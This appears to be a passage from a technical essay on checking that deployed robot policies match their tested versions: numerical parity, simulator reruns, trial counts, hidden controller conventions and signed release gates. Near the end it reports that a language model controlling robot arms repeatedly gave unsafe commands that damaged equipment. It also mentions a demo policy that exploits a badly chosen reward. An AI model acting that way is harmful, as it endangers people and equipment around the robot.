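A correct export still changes the network's outputs slightly. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations matters. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

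The order in which numbers are added depends on the kernel, the program that carries out the network's calculations on a particular processor. *Training-Inference Kernel Contracts* (Xu and Wu, 2026) discusses this problem for language models. Different kernels for the same operation may therefore return slightly different scores for the possible next tokens. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. A VLA model that encodes its actions as tokens could choose a different movement for the same reason.

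Lower precision usually has a larger effect. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so if they cover the range from −1 to 1, rounding can change a value by up to about 0.004. With the G1 knee's scale and stiffness, an error of that size moves the target by 0.0014 radian and changes the torque by about 0.14 newton-metres. The total error can be larger, because an 8-bit network also rounds its intermediate results.

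That 0.004 is almost 800 times the difference Ou and colleagues found between the two copies of their network. A tolerance wide enough for the 8-bit version would also let a badly copied network pass. Comparing each converted version with the one before it avoids this problem, because each conversion can have its own tolerance.

A small numerical error can still have a large effect near a threshold. π0.5 outputs a number for the gripper, and the surrounding code closes the gripper if that number is above 0.5, so a change from 0.499 to 0.501 switches the decision from open to closed. The parity test should therefore measure both the difference in the number and how often the final gripper decision changes.

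In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited π0.5's weights directly. In one experiment, they changed a single number to make the policy close the gripper more readily. On fixed recorded inputs, the average gripper command rose by 0.109, and the number of "close" commands rose from 674 to 781 out of 1,440. In live simulated trials on seven tasks, the edited and original policies each succeeded in 117 of 240 trials. The outcome changed in 74 trials, with 37 gains and 37 losses. Comparing outputs on the recorded inputs therefore showed a change that the total success rates did not. The result also means that a clear difference in a parity test isn't necessarily harmful.

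### A contract for numerical differences

Xu and Wu propose that teams write down which differences between kernels they will accept. Their kernel contract has five parts, four groups of clauses and a policy for responding to violations:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical clauses | differences in the network's raw scores | 99th percentile of the difference at most 0.15 |
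| Statistical clauses | differences in behaviour | the five most likely tokens overlap by at least 98% on safety prompts |
| Runtime clauses | speed, memory use and failures | 95% of responses within 120 milliseconds |
| Observability clauses | records needed to repeat a case | kernel version and random seed |
| Escalation policy | response to a violation | switch to a more precise kernel |

Each clause names the inputs it applies to, because the average change over all inputs can stay within the limit even when the policy's outputs change a lot on a rare but important group. For a robot, that group might be the first steps after a reset or positions near a joint limit.

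A limit on how much the raw scores differ between the two versions also limits how much their expected rewards differ. The total-variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one version gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the other gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the distance is 0.05. Xu and Wu show that if no score changes by more than ε, at the usual sampling temperature of 1, the distance is at most about ε. If rewards lie between −R and R, the expected reward then changes by at most 2R times the distance. With ε = 0.15 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 0.30.

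This guarantee weakens quickly for robots. If a policy encodes one movement as seven tokens, the seven distances can add up to 1.05, which is more than the largest possible distance of 1, so the bound rules out nothing after a single movement. Xu and Wu acknowledge that their bounds are loose and don't directly control whole sequences. For a robot, measuring the change in the joint targets is simpler and more informative for engineers.

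Their example clauses also need care. A limit on the 99th percentile places no limit on the worst 1% of inputs, and a policy that runs fifty times a second would meet such an input every two seconds on average. The rule that a clause passes if its measurement doesn't exceed the threshold works for errors but not for token overlap, where larger is better. Under that rule, complete agreement would fail the 98% clause and no agreement would pass. Anyone who turns the sketch into a release check would have to record the direction of each comparison, and should test the check itself on a pair of versions that obviously disagree.

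Xu and Wu provide proofs and a plan for five experiments, but no experimental results. They wrote the contract for language models. One of its remedies is to switch to a slower, more precise kernel, which is reasonable for a chatbot, but a walking robot that needs a new action every 20 milliseconds could fall while it waits.

### Running the robot's code in a second simulator

Recorded inputs can't show how an error develops once the robot's motion differs from the recording. Engineers test this by connecting the deployed version to a simulator, where each command affects the next sensor reading. Three of the projects from earlier sections do this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

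UniLab's prototype loads the exported network, configuration file and reference movement that will later run on the robot. This tests whether the three files work together. But users still have to write robot code that advances the reference movement the same way the prototype does, and a mistake in that code would not appear in the prototype.

Zhao and colleagues use the same exported descriptor for MuJoCo and the real robot. They give the simulated robot identical scripted commands in the training simulator and in MuJoCo, such as a gradual change in walking speed or body height, and measure tracking, joint acceleration, jerk and violations of joint limits. The script makes the results easier to compare, because with random commands one version might have received more sharp turns.

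Shehata replays the exported dance policy in MuJoCo through the same runtime code the robot uses. Of the three, this comes closest to testing the deployed version, because a mistake in that code can also affect the simulated robot.

If the robot behaves similarly in both simulators, the exported files are probably complete, and the code probably interprets them well enough for the task. Similar behavior also shows that the policy tolerates at least one other model of the physics. It doesn't prove that every setting is correct, because the policy's feedback may compensate for a small error. The comparison also doesn't test the real sensor and motor drivers, which the simulator replaces.

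If the robot fails in the second simulator, either the physics or the code could be responsible, since both have changed. Engineers can separate the two by connecting the deployed version to the original simulator as well. The cause is probably the physics if the robot works there, and probably the code or the settings if it fails in both.

Simulated results can be poor predictors of how the real robot will perform, even when the software matches. The first version of Shehata's dance policy completed 98.3% of its ten-second training episodes without failing, but on hardware it fell after roughly ten seconds. The third version had a lower simulated reward than the second (35.4 against 40.3) but danced better on the real floor. Shehata also writes that the files with corrupted settings failed only on the physical robot, so a simulator run does not replace comparing the settings.

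### Policies that sample their actions

Some policies are designed to give different actions for the same observation. π0.5 starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of actions, so two correct copies will produce different actions unless they start with the same noise.

Abbas and Seraj investigated why π0.5 dropped a cube before reaching a bowl. They took 21 recorded decisions to let go and changed only the instruction, keeping the images, robot state and noise fixed. When they renamed the cube, π0.5 still let go in all 21 cases. When they placed the words "in the bowl" directly after the cube's name instead of after a second object, it let go in only one to three, so the wording caused the change. A parity test can use the same design, changing only the software version.

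If the robot's software doesn't let engineers supply the noise, they can sample many actions from each version for the same observation and compare the two distributions. Comparing averages isn't enough. A correct policy might pass a cup on the left half the time and on the right the other half, so its average path goes straight through the cup. A faulty version that always drives into the cup would have the same average.

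Comparing the share of actions on each side works better. With 100 draws per version and a true share of 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 14 percentage points. With 1,000 draws, this falls to about 4 points. The draws take little time because no robot has to move. If a policy gives explicit probabilities for its tokens, a program can calculate the total-variation distance between the versions at each token without sampling.

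Closer agreement on recorded decisions doesn't always mean better performance. Abbas and Seraj built several edits to make a policy respond to an instruction as it did to a clearer wording of it. The edit that best matched the desired actions on recorded inputs succeeded in 43 of 64 live trials, while a less exact one succeeded in 55. So if the tested and shipped versions differ by more than rounding, engineers also need live trials.

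### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the evaluated version succeeds 90% of the time and the deployed version only 80%. A common standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that it raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equal versions and detects the real fall in 80% of comparisons. The usual approximation for the number of trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

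Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials per version. Abbas and Seraj's episodes last up to 30 or 60 seconds, depending on the task. On a real arm, 200 episodes of 30 seconds would take 100 minutes for each version, not counting the time to put the objects back. Detecting a fall of five points instead of ten takes more than three times as many trials.

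Many comparisons are much smaller. Ou and colleagues ran their 8-bit policy in 30 simulated episodes, and it succeeded in 19, compared with 21 for the original. They concluded that reduced precision did not contribute meaningfully to the policy's difficulties in that scene. But if the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 30 percentage points worse to 17 better. The result is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss that would make the drone unfit to ship.

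A non-significant difference between the tested and shipped versions is a weak reason to approve a release. Engineers can instead choose the largest drop in success rate they would accept and require the data to rule out anything larger. If both versions have a true success rate of 90% and the limit is ten percentage points, this takes about 110 trials per version at a one-sided 5% level with 80% power. With a limit of five points, it takes about 445.

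Starting both versions from the same scenes can reduce the number of trials. What matters then is how often the outcomes of a pair differ. For a ten-point fall, the approximate number of pairs is

n = 7.84 × (share of pairs with different outcomes) / 0.10²

If 12% of the pairs differ, about 94 pairs are enough. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, 26% of pairs will differ at these success rates, and about 204 pairs are needed, which is no fewer than if the two versions were run on different scenes.

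Trial length also matters. In Shehata's simulation, the final policies completed 99.7% of ten-second episodes, while the longest performance lasted 9.7 minutes. If every ten seconds carried the same independent risk of failure, a policy with a 99.7% completion rate would finish that performance 84% of the time, and one with a 99.4% rate would finish it only 70% of the time. Engineers would need far more ten-second trials than full-length ones to detect this difference.

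### When the same weights give different results

Abbas and Seraj's reruns are a warning against comparing versions before measuring this variation. They ran π0.5 in Isaac Sim with the same random seeds and unchanged weights. The stacking runs come from a companion study of theirs:

| Task | First run | Rerun | Pairs with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 26 of 64 | 23 of 64 | 37 of 64 (58%) |
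| Stacking, another rerun | 26 of 64 | 35 of 64 | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Stacking, new pair of runs | 24 of 64 | 27 of 64 | 29 of 64 (45%) |
| Placing butter | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The first two rows share a first run, so they are not independent evidence. Even so, the stacking results suggest that the matched seeds were almost useless for predicting success. At these success rates, about half of the pairs would differ if the two runs were unrelated. In the butter task, the rerun alone produced an apparent drop of 37.5 points.

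Abbas and Seraj calculate that 64 pairs can reliably detect a change of about 19 percentage points, assuming 30% of pairs differ in outcome. For stacking, where about half differed, the same formula gives about 25 points. In the companion study, lowering the gripper threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 appeared to raise successes from 23 to 36 out of 64, which would normally count as statistically significant. But an unchanged policy had also gone from 26 to 35. When they built a similar shift into the network and tested again, the edited and unedited policies each succeeded in 27 of 64 trials.

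The companion study found that the first camera images could differ between runs with the same seed and robot state, so in a stage-by-stage comparison the first difference appears before the policy. Abbas and Seraj haven't isolated the cause, but they suggest that the simulator's calculations on the graphics processor vary slightly and that the policy amplifies the differences by executing several actions before its next observation.

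Not every simulator varies this much. In Pakdamansavoji's benchmark, 283 of 293 runs repeated without a change matched the original exactly, and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction. The benchmark uses another simulator and repeats the stored actions for the first part of each run, so the two studies don't show which of these makes its runs more repeatable. They do show that engineers should rerun the tested version and compare its results with the earlier run before they attribute a changed outcome to the shipped version. Abbas and Seraj also alternate which policy runs first, so that a gradual change in the test setup doesn't always favour the same version.

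### What a proof can cover

A parity test covers only the inputs engineers have recorded. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification as an attempt to prove that a program satisfies a precise specification. For two versions to count as equivalent in practice, the specification might require their joint targets to differ by at most 0.001 radian for every observation within the sensors' range.

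Two test actions are enough to compare some of the code around the policy. The formula "default pose + scale × action" describes a straight line, and two points determine a straight line. If both versions use this formula and return the same targets for actions of 0 and 1, they return the same target for every action, apart from rounding. Clipping adds corners to the line, so its limits need separate checks.

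Neural networks are much harder to verify. Many contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has two modes, so ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and every additional unit doubles the maximum. A verifier can avoid listing the combinations by calculating the range of values each layer could produce, but the result may be too imprecise to use.

Suppose one version multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 2 and the other multiplies it by 1.98. The outputs never differ by more than 0.02. If a verifier calculates their ranges separately, it gets 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.98, and can conclude only that the difference is at most 2. To prove a useful bound, the verifier has to track the difference between the versions through the calculation.

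Xu and Wu write that current verifiers handle only small networks and short sequences, and that large deployed transformers, the type of network behind most VLA models, are several orders of magnitude beyond what those verifiers can handle. Among robot policies, Shehata's dance network has about 250,000 weights, the drone's has 1.12 million, and π0.5 has about 3.35 billion. The first two are far more plausible candidates for a proof, but the proof would still have to account for rounding on the actual processor, and it would cover only the code inside the specification.

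In conformance testing, a less ambitious method, engineers give two control systems the same inputs and check that their outputs stay close over time, often allowing for a small delay. If a knee moves at 5 radians a second and one version runs one 20-millisecond step late, the two angles always differ by 0.1 radian, even though the movement is otherwise identical. A comparison that allows no delay would reject the delayed version, while one that allows 20 milliseconds would accept it. The allowance should come from the delay limit in the contract, because a delay that is harmless for an arm may make a walking robot fall.

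A program can also search for inputs that make the versions disagree. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. It can score how far a run is from violating a requirement. If the joint targets may differ by at most 0.02 radian and the largest difference in a run is 0.015, the score is 0.005. The search, called falsification, changes the inputs to push this score below zero. Finding no violation doesn't guarantee that none exists, but engineers can add any inputs that cause violations to their recordings for the next parity test.

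## Using test motions when the controller's conventions are undocumented

To compare settings or run a parity test, engineers need access to the deployed code, which some manufacturers don't provide. If the motor controller is closed and no manual records which way a positive command turns the left elbow, engineers can't complete the deployed specification from files alone. They can still send a small known command, measure how the robot moves, and rule out every convention that is inconsistent with that movement.

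*Reflective VLA* (2026), a method for policies that learn from the results of their recent actions, includes a test in which actual motion differs from commanded motion by a constant offset. A program can recover this offset by comparing commands with their results.

### Two pulses on two joints

Suppose a controller accepts two numbers, each a change in a joint angle. The engineers expect channel 1 to move the shoulder and channel 2 the elbow, with positive commands increasing both angles. The joints could be swapped and either direction could be reversed, which makes eight possible conventions. The engineers send +0.05 radian to channel 1 and then to channel 2. Four of the eight conventions predict these responses:

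| Convention | Pulse on channel 1 | Pulse on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | shoulder +0.05 | elbow +0.05 |
| Joints swapped | elbow +0.05 | shoulder +0.05 |
| Shoulder reversed | shoulder −0.05 | elbow +0.05 |
| Elbow reversed | shoulder +0.05 | elbow −0.05 |

If the first pulse moves the elbow by −0.05, the joints are swapped and the elbow is reversed. That rules out six conventions, and the second pulse shows whether the shoulder is reversed too. Sending both pulses at once would be less informative, because both joints would move by +0.05 whether or not they were swapped. Six channels allow 46,080 combinations of order and direction, but six separate pulses are enough to tell them apart.

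The robot's sensor readings may not reveal that its elbow joint moves in the opposite direction from the simulated one. If the joint's motor and angle sensor are both reversed relative to the simulation, a positive command still produces a positive reading, so an engineer has to watch the arm to notice.

Pulses can also measure the strength and delay of the response. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* describes a 30-step sequence for a robot arm. The sequence moves the hand along or around one axis for two steps, moves it back for two, and then repeats this for the other five axes. The size of the response gives the gain, and its timing gives the delay. The commands for each axis add up to zero, so any remaining displacement suggests a constant force, such as the weight of a payload. In simulation, the average error in the estimated gain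 was 1.8%, compared with 13 to 15% for three sequences that moved all axes at once.

A delay can look like a reversed sign. If the response comes two steps late, the hand may move forward just as the commands push it back. A simpler version of the method, which estimated only the gain, could therefore invert the policy's commands. It never succeeded under delays of one or two steps, although the uncorrected policy succeeded in 98% and 92% of trials, respectively, on one group of tasks. The full method tries delays of zero to three steps and keeps the one that best fits the response. It found the correct delay in all 360 test sequences.

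### Recovering a hidden convention in simulation

*ActionShift*, an unreviewed preprint based entirely on simulation, tests how well programs can work out conventions they haven't been told. A layer of code between the policy and a simulated arm applies a hidden convention with seven parts: which number drives which axis, the sign of each number, its scale, whether targets are absolute or relative, the reference frame, the delay, and the direction of the gripper. The four tasks are picking up, pushing, pulling and stacking cubes. The policies' weights don't change during the test.

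Success fell from as much as 1.000 to between 0.000 and 0.007 when the convention was hidden. Policies trained by imitation failed just as badly as those trained by reinforcement learning. The results on PickCube, the picking task, show how much each kind of prior information helped:

| Information available to the program | Success on PickCube |
|---|---|
| The convention itself (the "oracle") | 1.000 |
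| Nine candidates and six selected test motions | 0.987 |
| Nine candidates and no test motions | 0.929 |
| Only the grammar, the possible values of each part | 0.458 |
| A network trained to identify conventions by passive observation | 0.000 |
| None | 0.000 |

When there are nine candidates, the program assigns a probability to each. After every movement, it raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the result well. It chooses each test motion to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. The 0.987 figure comes from 600 trials that used only two hidden conventions, so it may not hold for others.

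Most of the recovery came from the list of candidates. Without any test motions, the program could still reach 0.929 by observing the policy's own movements. On the stacking task, the selected motions scored slightly lower than no test motions (0.910 against 0.945), though with 200 trials each, the difference could be due to chance. There is a stronger reason to use separate test motions on a real robot, where the policy's first movements might follow the wrong convention close to objects and people.

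The grammar alone was much less useful, partly because the hand's position doesn't show which way the gripper works. Measuring the fingers as well raised success from 0.458 to 0.715. Absolute targets were also a problem, but for one group of conventions that use them, holding each test command for several steps raised success on PickCube from 0.000 to 0.790. This probably works because the arm keeps moving under a repeated relative command but stops once it reaches an absolute target.

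The trained network failed mostly on direction. According to *ActionShift baselines*, the page that accompanies the published networks, the network identified signs correctly 55.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. If errors on the six axes were independent, it would get all six signs right only about 3% of the time.

Engineers can usually list candidate conventions from the manufacturer's other products and common software libraries. But a program that must choose from that list will choose a wrong convention if the right one is missing. A release check should therefore require the best-fitting candidate to predict the measured motion closely, and block the release if it doesn't.

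*ActionShift* also includes a program that stops testing once the remaining candidates would lead to nearly the same commands for the task. It needed 2.9 test motions on average instead of six, with about the same success. A release check should continue past that point, because the robot's next task may depend on the differences between those candidates.

### Why delay needs a different remedy

The oracle translates every action correctly, but with delays of two to four steps, the actions still arrive late. Under those delays, it succeeded in only 2.7% of PickCube trials, 15.3% of pushing trials, 32.2% of pulling trials and no stacking trials.

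Suppose a policy moves the hand 1 cm per step until the hand has travelled 3 cm. With a delay of four steps, four more commands are already on their way when the policy receives the 3 cm reading. The hand stops at 7 cm, and the policy then has to bring it back with the same delay. Correcting a sign or a joint order doesn't prevent this overshoot.

*ActionShift* therefore uses new policies, trained with random delays and with their last four actions in the observation, which indicate the movements still to come. Success under delay rose to 52.8% on PickCube and 41.5% on pushing. However, without the long delays, the new picking policy succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, whereas the original had been almost perfect. Engineers who discover such a delay just before release may have to retrain the policy and repeat its evaluation, because changing a setting may not be enough.

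Some policies tolerate delay much better, including the one that still succeeded in 92% of trials with a two-step delay. It executes a chunk of actions between observations, so a delay mainly affects the end of each chunk. The correction method makes the arm wait there until the late commands have finished, which raised success to 99%. The delay limit in a contract should therefore come from tests of the particular policy.

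### Inferring conventions from old recordings

If a robot has already moved, its logs may be enough to identify the controller's convention without new test motions. Attri's *ActionABI*, a companion to *ActionShift* by the same author, describes a program for such logs. For each candidate convention, the program translates the recorded commands into predicted movements and compares them with the recorded ones. If other candidates fit about as well as the best, it keeps them all without choosing one. It writes a converter only if the evidence settles every required part of the convention.

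This caution matters most when the recording contains little information. Attri constructed 100 artificial cases, and in 25 of them the robot didn't move enough to distinguish the candidates. A program that always took the best fit gave a single unjustified answer in all 25. ActionABI did not give a single answer in any of those 25 and made no such error in the other 75.

The program did worse on 90 recordings from simulated picking. The best-fitting candidate had the right joint order for 80% of channels and the right sign for 84%, but the right scale for only 31%. The simulated arm moved only about 0.6 times as far as commanded, so the program couldn't distinguish a small scale from a weak controller. It also couldn't determine the gripper's direction from the hand's position. After Attri corrected the program, it no longer presented wrong answers as certain, but the candidates it kept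 included the true convention in only 39% of recordings.

Attri also ran the program on 35 public robot datasets, whose documentation covers 139 parts of their conventions. The program settled five of these, and all five agreed with the documentation. It left 115 undecided, including the gripper direction in every dataset. The gripper needs a test because, according to the documentation, a value of 1 opens it in one family of datasets and closes it in another.

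Checking recordings is an easy first step in a release check and can occasionally expose a conflict. If the program returns no decision, the entry should stay open until someone tests it on the robot.

### Staged tests on a real robot

Menlo's software documentation includes a manual version of this procedure, in which builders connect actuators one at a time on a bench to assign and verify the identities of all 25 before assembling the humanoid. This prevents swapped joints at a stage when a wrong movement can do little damage. A builder who skips the step may have to take the robot apart again.

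For an assembled G1, UniLab recommends four stages, starting with the torque-off test already described. The guide states what the first two should confirm, and the faults listed for the last two follow from what changes at each stage:

| Stage | Faults that can first appear |
|---|---|
| Robot on a gantry, policy running, torque off | wrong axis or joint order in the inputs, wrong "previous action" |
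| Torque on, an operator holding the robot | swapped or reversed outputs, wrong scale or default pose |
| Robot on the gantry, reference motion at half speed | wrong gains, delays, jumps in the reference clock |
| Robot standing alone at full speed, gantry removed last | faults that depend on full load or fast movement |

Output faults can't appear in the first stage because the motors produce no force. A reversed joint would first push the wrong way in the second stage, while a person is holding the robot. A safer procedure would add a step before the second stage that sends each joint a small pulse under a low torque limit, with the robot still on the gantry and the policy switched off.

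In the half-speed stage, the code also has to halve the reference velocities, because the policy receives them along with the reference positions. Otherwise the test introduces a new mismatch. A jump can't be tested this way, because gravity stays the same when the reference motion slows down.

### Replies in the wrong order

Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* describes a fault that could occur even if every setting was correct. The firmware of Menlo's two-legged robot requested the actuators' positions one after another over a shared data line, but the replies could arrive in a different order. The policy treated old and reordered readings as real leg movements and overcorrected, which set off oscillations across both legs.

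Even slightly old readings can cause trouble. Menlo's policy runs fifty times a second, so a late reply can leave the knee's reading one 20-millisecond step old. For a fast-moving knee, that is an error of 0.1 radian, as in the conformance-testing example. The error disappears when the knee stops, so an engineer who checks the readings on a stationary robot won't find it.

Comparing settings would miss this fault because the joint order, gains and control rate can all match. A parity test can also miss it unless engineers record each message with its arrival time.

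Menlo changed the firmware to read the actuators at the intended rate and wait for the replies in the expected order. But the oscillation also occurred because the simulated joints had too little damping, and the policy had learned to move accordingly. Menlo reports that fixing either problem alone was not enough and gives no measurements of their separate effects. A settings comparison would probably have missed the damping problem too, because poor gains can be identical in both versions.

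Menlo now looks for timing faults before using the robot. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) describes running the unmodified firmware with a simulated robot. A program between them imitates the data line and delays each reply by a random 0.4 to 2 milliseconds, whereas the motor's datasheet specifies 0.4. This setup can show, for example, what happens if the control loop finishes before a motor has replied.

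Joint readings differ in age even when they arrive in the right order. According to Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk*, the hip readings are 6 to 9 milliseconds old by the time the ankle readings arrive. Menlo reproduces this in training by assigning the longest delays to the joints that are read first. If the firmware's reading order later changes, those delays will apply to the wrong joints, so the contract should include the reading order and the expected age of each group's readings.

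### The risks of moving first

A test command that causes a small motion under one convention can cause a large one under another. If the elbow is at 1.2 radians, as in the earlier example of absolute and relative actions, a command of +0.05 would make a controller that takes absolute targets swing the arm almost to zero. Moving the joint close to its zero position by hand before the test keeps the motion small under both conventions. Sending the command twice then reveals which convention the controller uses, because a relative controller moves the joint to about 0.10 radians and an absolute one leaves it at 0.05.

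If the joint doesn't move in response to a test command, the cause could be static friction, wrong units or a disconnected channel. Raising the command sharply is dangerous because the joint may suddenly break free. Engineers should increase it in small steps under a low torque limit, with the joint's full range clear of people and objects.

These precautions are needed even when the policy is capable. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to control robot arms directly. When they reversed the coordinate axes in simulation without explaining the change, the model still picked up the object in four of eight scenes that it had solved with normal axes. In one success, it noted that it had confused forward and backward. But the researchers stopped their tests on real hardware after the model repeatedly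 gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. They don't link the damage to a wrong convention, but a policy that learns a convention by trial and error has to make some wrong movements first, and on hardware a single wrong movement may break something.

Automatically correcting a robot's commands based on its test motions is also risky. In the study with the 30-step sequence, the correction raised success with a controller three times as stiff from 15% to 96% on one group of tasks. With a much softer controller, it lowered success from 79% to 62% on another group, because the method's simple model of gain, delay and constant force didn't describe that controller well. The model also doesn't cover commands for one axis that move another. On a real arm carrying 200 grams, the full method raised successes from four to eight out of ten trials, too few to rule out chance. Until there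 is better evidence, it is safer for a release check to report the measured difference and block the release than to correct the commands and continue.

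## Making a match a condition of release

Suppose the tested and shipped versions match on Monday, and an engineer changes one gain on the robot on Tuesday. The test results no longer describe the version the robot runs. To enforce the match, the team has to tie the results to exact files and settings and prevent the robot from running anything else.

### Tying test results to exact files

SHA-256 is a common method of computing hashes, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Engineers can therefore treat files with matching SHA-256 hashes as identical.

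The hashes have to cover more than the weights. In *Physical AI*, a release also includes the preprocessing, the code that adapts actions to the controller, the controller settings, the message-passing configuration, the firmware, the calibration and a description of the skill. Changing any of these can invalidate earlier evidence about the interface or its timing. A program can hash each part, list the hashes in a manifest, and hash the manifest. The test report cites this last hash. If someone changes the knee's default angle, the hashes of the settings file and the manifest both change, and the hash in the report no longer matches the release.

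A matching hash doesn't show that the test was any good. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, would record signed assessments on a public blockchain, but acknowledges that this shows only that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. The record doesn't show that the evaluator was competent, the test was valid, or the approval still applies.

For example, the online robotics course zero2robot publishes 16 exported policies for browser demonstrations, each with a contract version and a SHA-256 hash, and a program verifies the hashes when it builds the site. One file, "height_hack", has a valid hash like the others, although it belongs to the chapter on rewards and is presumably a deliberately bad policy that exploits a badly chosen reward.

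A hash stored next to a file also gives little protection against deliberate tampering, because an attacker can replace both. To prevent this, the person responsible for the release adds a digital signature to the manifest using a private key, and the robot verifies it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed manifest. But the signature remains valid after engineers discover a fault in the release, so the robot also needs an up-to-date list of withdrawn releases.

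Requiring the shipped file to have the checkpoint's hash is too strict when engineers have a legitimate reason to convert the network. Exporting a checkpoint to ONNX, for example, changes the hash even if the two networks' outputs differ only by rounding, so the gate would block every exported policy. Instead, the signed record can contain the hash of the checkpoint, the version and settings of the conversion program, the hash of the exported file, and the result of a parity test between the two networks. The file on the robot then has to match only the hash of the exported file.

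Evaluating the exported file itself is simpler still. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they ran π0.5 on a real Franka arm with the same policy files and launch file they had used for simulated benchmarks, and changed only the software on the robot's side. The hashes of the policy files stay the same in such an arrangement, but the robot's software still needs its own check.

### From a failed check to a blocked release

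*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a release gate for language models. The gate checks a file's format, verifies any signatures and records of origin, and scans the file for known dangers. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file, and always logs the decision.

Quarantine would be useful for robots too. A wrong joint order should block a release outright. But if the only unconfirmed entry is the left elbow's direction, because nobody has moved the joint yet, engineers need to install the software on one test robot to check it. The gate could allow only that installation. It should be stricter about signatures, though, and treat a missing one as a failure.

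If users copy policy files straight to the robot, as Asimov's users do, a check in the company's build system doesn't cover those files, so the robot needs its own check at start-up. Before enabling the motors, a program can verify the manifest's signature, recompute the hashes of the installed files, and compare the effective gains, joint order, firmware version and calibration with the manifest.

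Checking once may not be enough. On Shehata's dance robot, the program would have to check the gains again after every switch between walking and dancing. If that check fails, it is safer to return to the walking policy and not start the dance than to cut the torque, which could make the robot fall over.

*RoboLineage* (2026) is an open-source system that records how robot policies develop from one version to the next. Before training, it freezes the list of accepted recordings, their hashes, and the training command. After training, it stores the checkpoint's hash, the version it came from, any compatibility constraints, and the earlier version to return to if something goes wrong. Nobody can edit this record after it is created. None of the listed fields is specifically for PD gains, although the compatibility constraints could include them.

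After the evaluation, a language-model agent writes a deployment ticket that recommends deploying the policy, holding it, rolling back or collecting more data. The ticket lists the evidence, the risks that should block the release and the approvals needed. Operators have to confirm a deployment or rollback, which is then executed by the laboratory's own software rather than by *RoboLineage*.

This division makes sense because a language model can misread the evidence. But it also means that a recommendation to hold is only advice unless the laboratory's software refuses to install a policy without an approved ticket. The experiments mostly measure how well the system selects training data and how much time it saves, and they don't show whether the tickets prevent bad releases. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test the records, frozen datasets and tickets separately. It also didn't test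 the system on a distributed fleet.

### Which changes need which tests

Repeating a full evaluation after every edit would make releases very slow, so teams need rules for smaller changes. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for embodied capability modules, which are separately published pieces of robot software for tasks such as navigation or grasping. Each module's contract describes its inputs and outputs, its behavioural assumptions, the resources and permissions it needs, how it recovers from failures, and which versions it works with.

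The differences between the old contract and the new one determine the class of a release:

| Class | What changed | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | nothing in the first five parts of the contract | promote |
| Resource-sensitive | sensors, computing power or timing needs | revalidate |
| Policy-sensitive | broader permissions | review by those who grant permissions |
| Recovery-sensitive | response to failures | revalidate |
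| Breaking | inputs, outputs or behaviour | migrate the software that depends on it |

("Policy" in this table means the rules about permissions, not the program that controls the robot.)

For example, version 2.0 of a grasping module might accept the same inputs as version 1.0 but need a graphics processor and respond to a failed grasp by trying a different one instead of gripping harder. Qin and colleagues' rules classify this as a major update, while ordinary version numbering could treat it as minor because the input format is unchanged.

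A release passes through up to four channels (sandbox, beta, stable and certified), with stricter requirements at each. Six gates control promotion, checking whether the contract is complete, whether the module is compatible with the others, whether its permissions, resources and recovery behaviour are acceptable, and whether operators can roll it back. A sandbox release needs only a partial contract, while a stable release needs a complete contract, a tested upgrade and a way to roll back.

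These classes aren't sufficient for learned policies. If engineers retrain a network and all the declared fields stay the same, the release counts as fully compatible, although the robot may move quite differently. Learned policies need rules based on what could have changed in the robot's motion. The following division is a judgement, not an established standard:

| Change since the full evaluation | Minimum work before release |
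|---|---|
| Wrong value on the robot corrected to the tested value | new comparison of settings |
| Same network in another file format, precision or processor | new comparison and parity test, plus live trials if the difference exceeds rounding |
| Camera recalibrated within its tolerance | calibration check and a short physical test |
| New motor firmware | new comparison, new delay measurements and trials of the affected motions |
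| New weights, or a deliberate change to gains, control rate, smoothing or rate limits | full evaluation |

A partial retest can also reveal that a full one is necessary. For example, if it shows that new firmware delays the knee by an extra 20 milliseconds, every walking result is in doubt.

Engineers should compare each release with the last version that passed a full evaluation, not just with the previous release. Suppose a joint target is allowed to change by at most 0.01 radian, and each of five successive conversions shifts it by 0.008 radian in the same direction. Every release passes when compared with the one before, but together the conversions move the target by 0.04 radian, four times the limit.

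### How many real faults the contracts predicted

Qin and colleagues tested their compatibility checker on faults that other developers had documented. The faults all came from systems built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot program. The researchers reconstructed the contracts from the modules' published interfaces and froze the checker's code before testing began.

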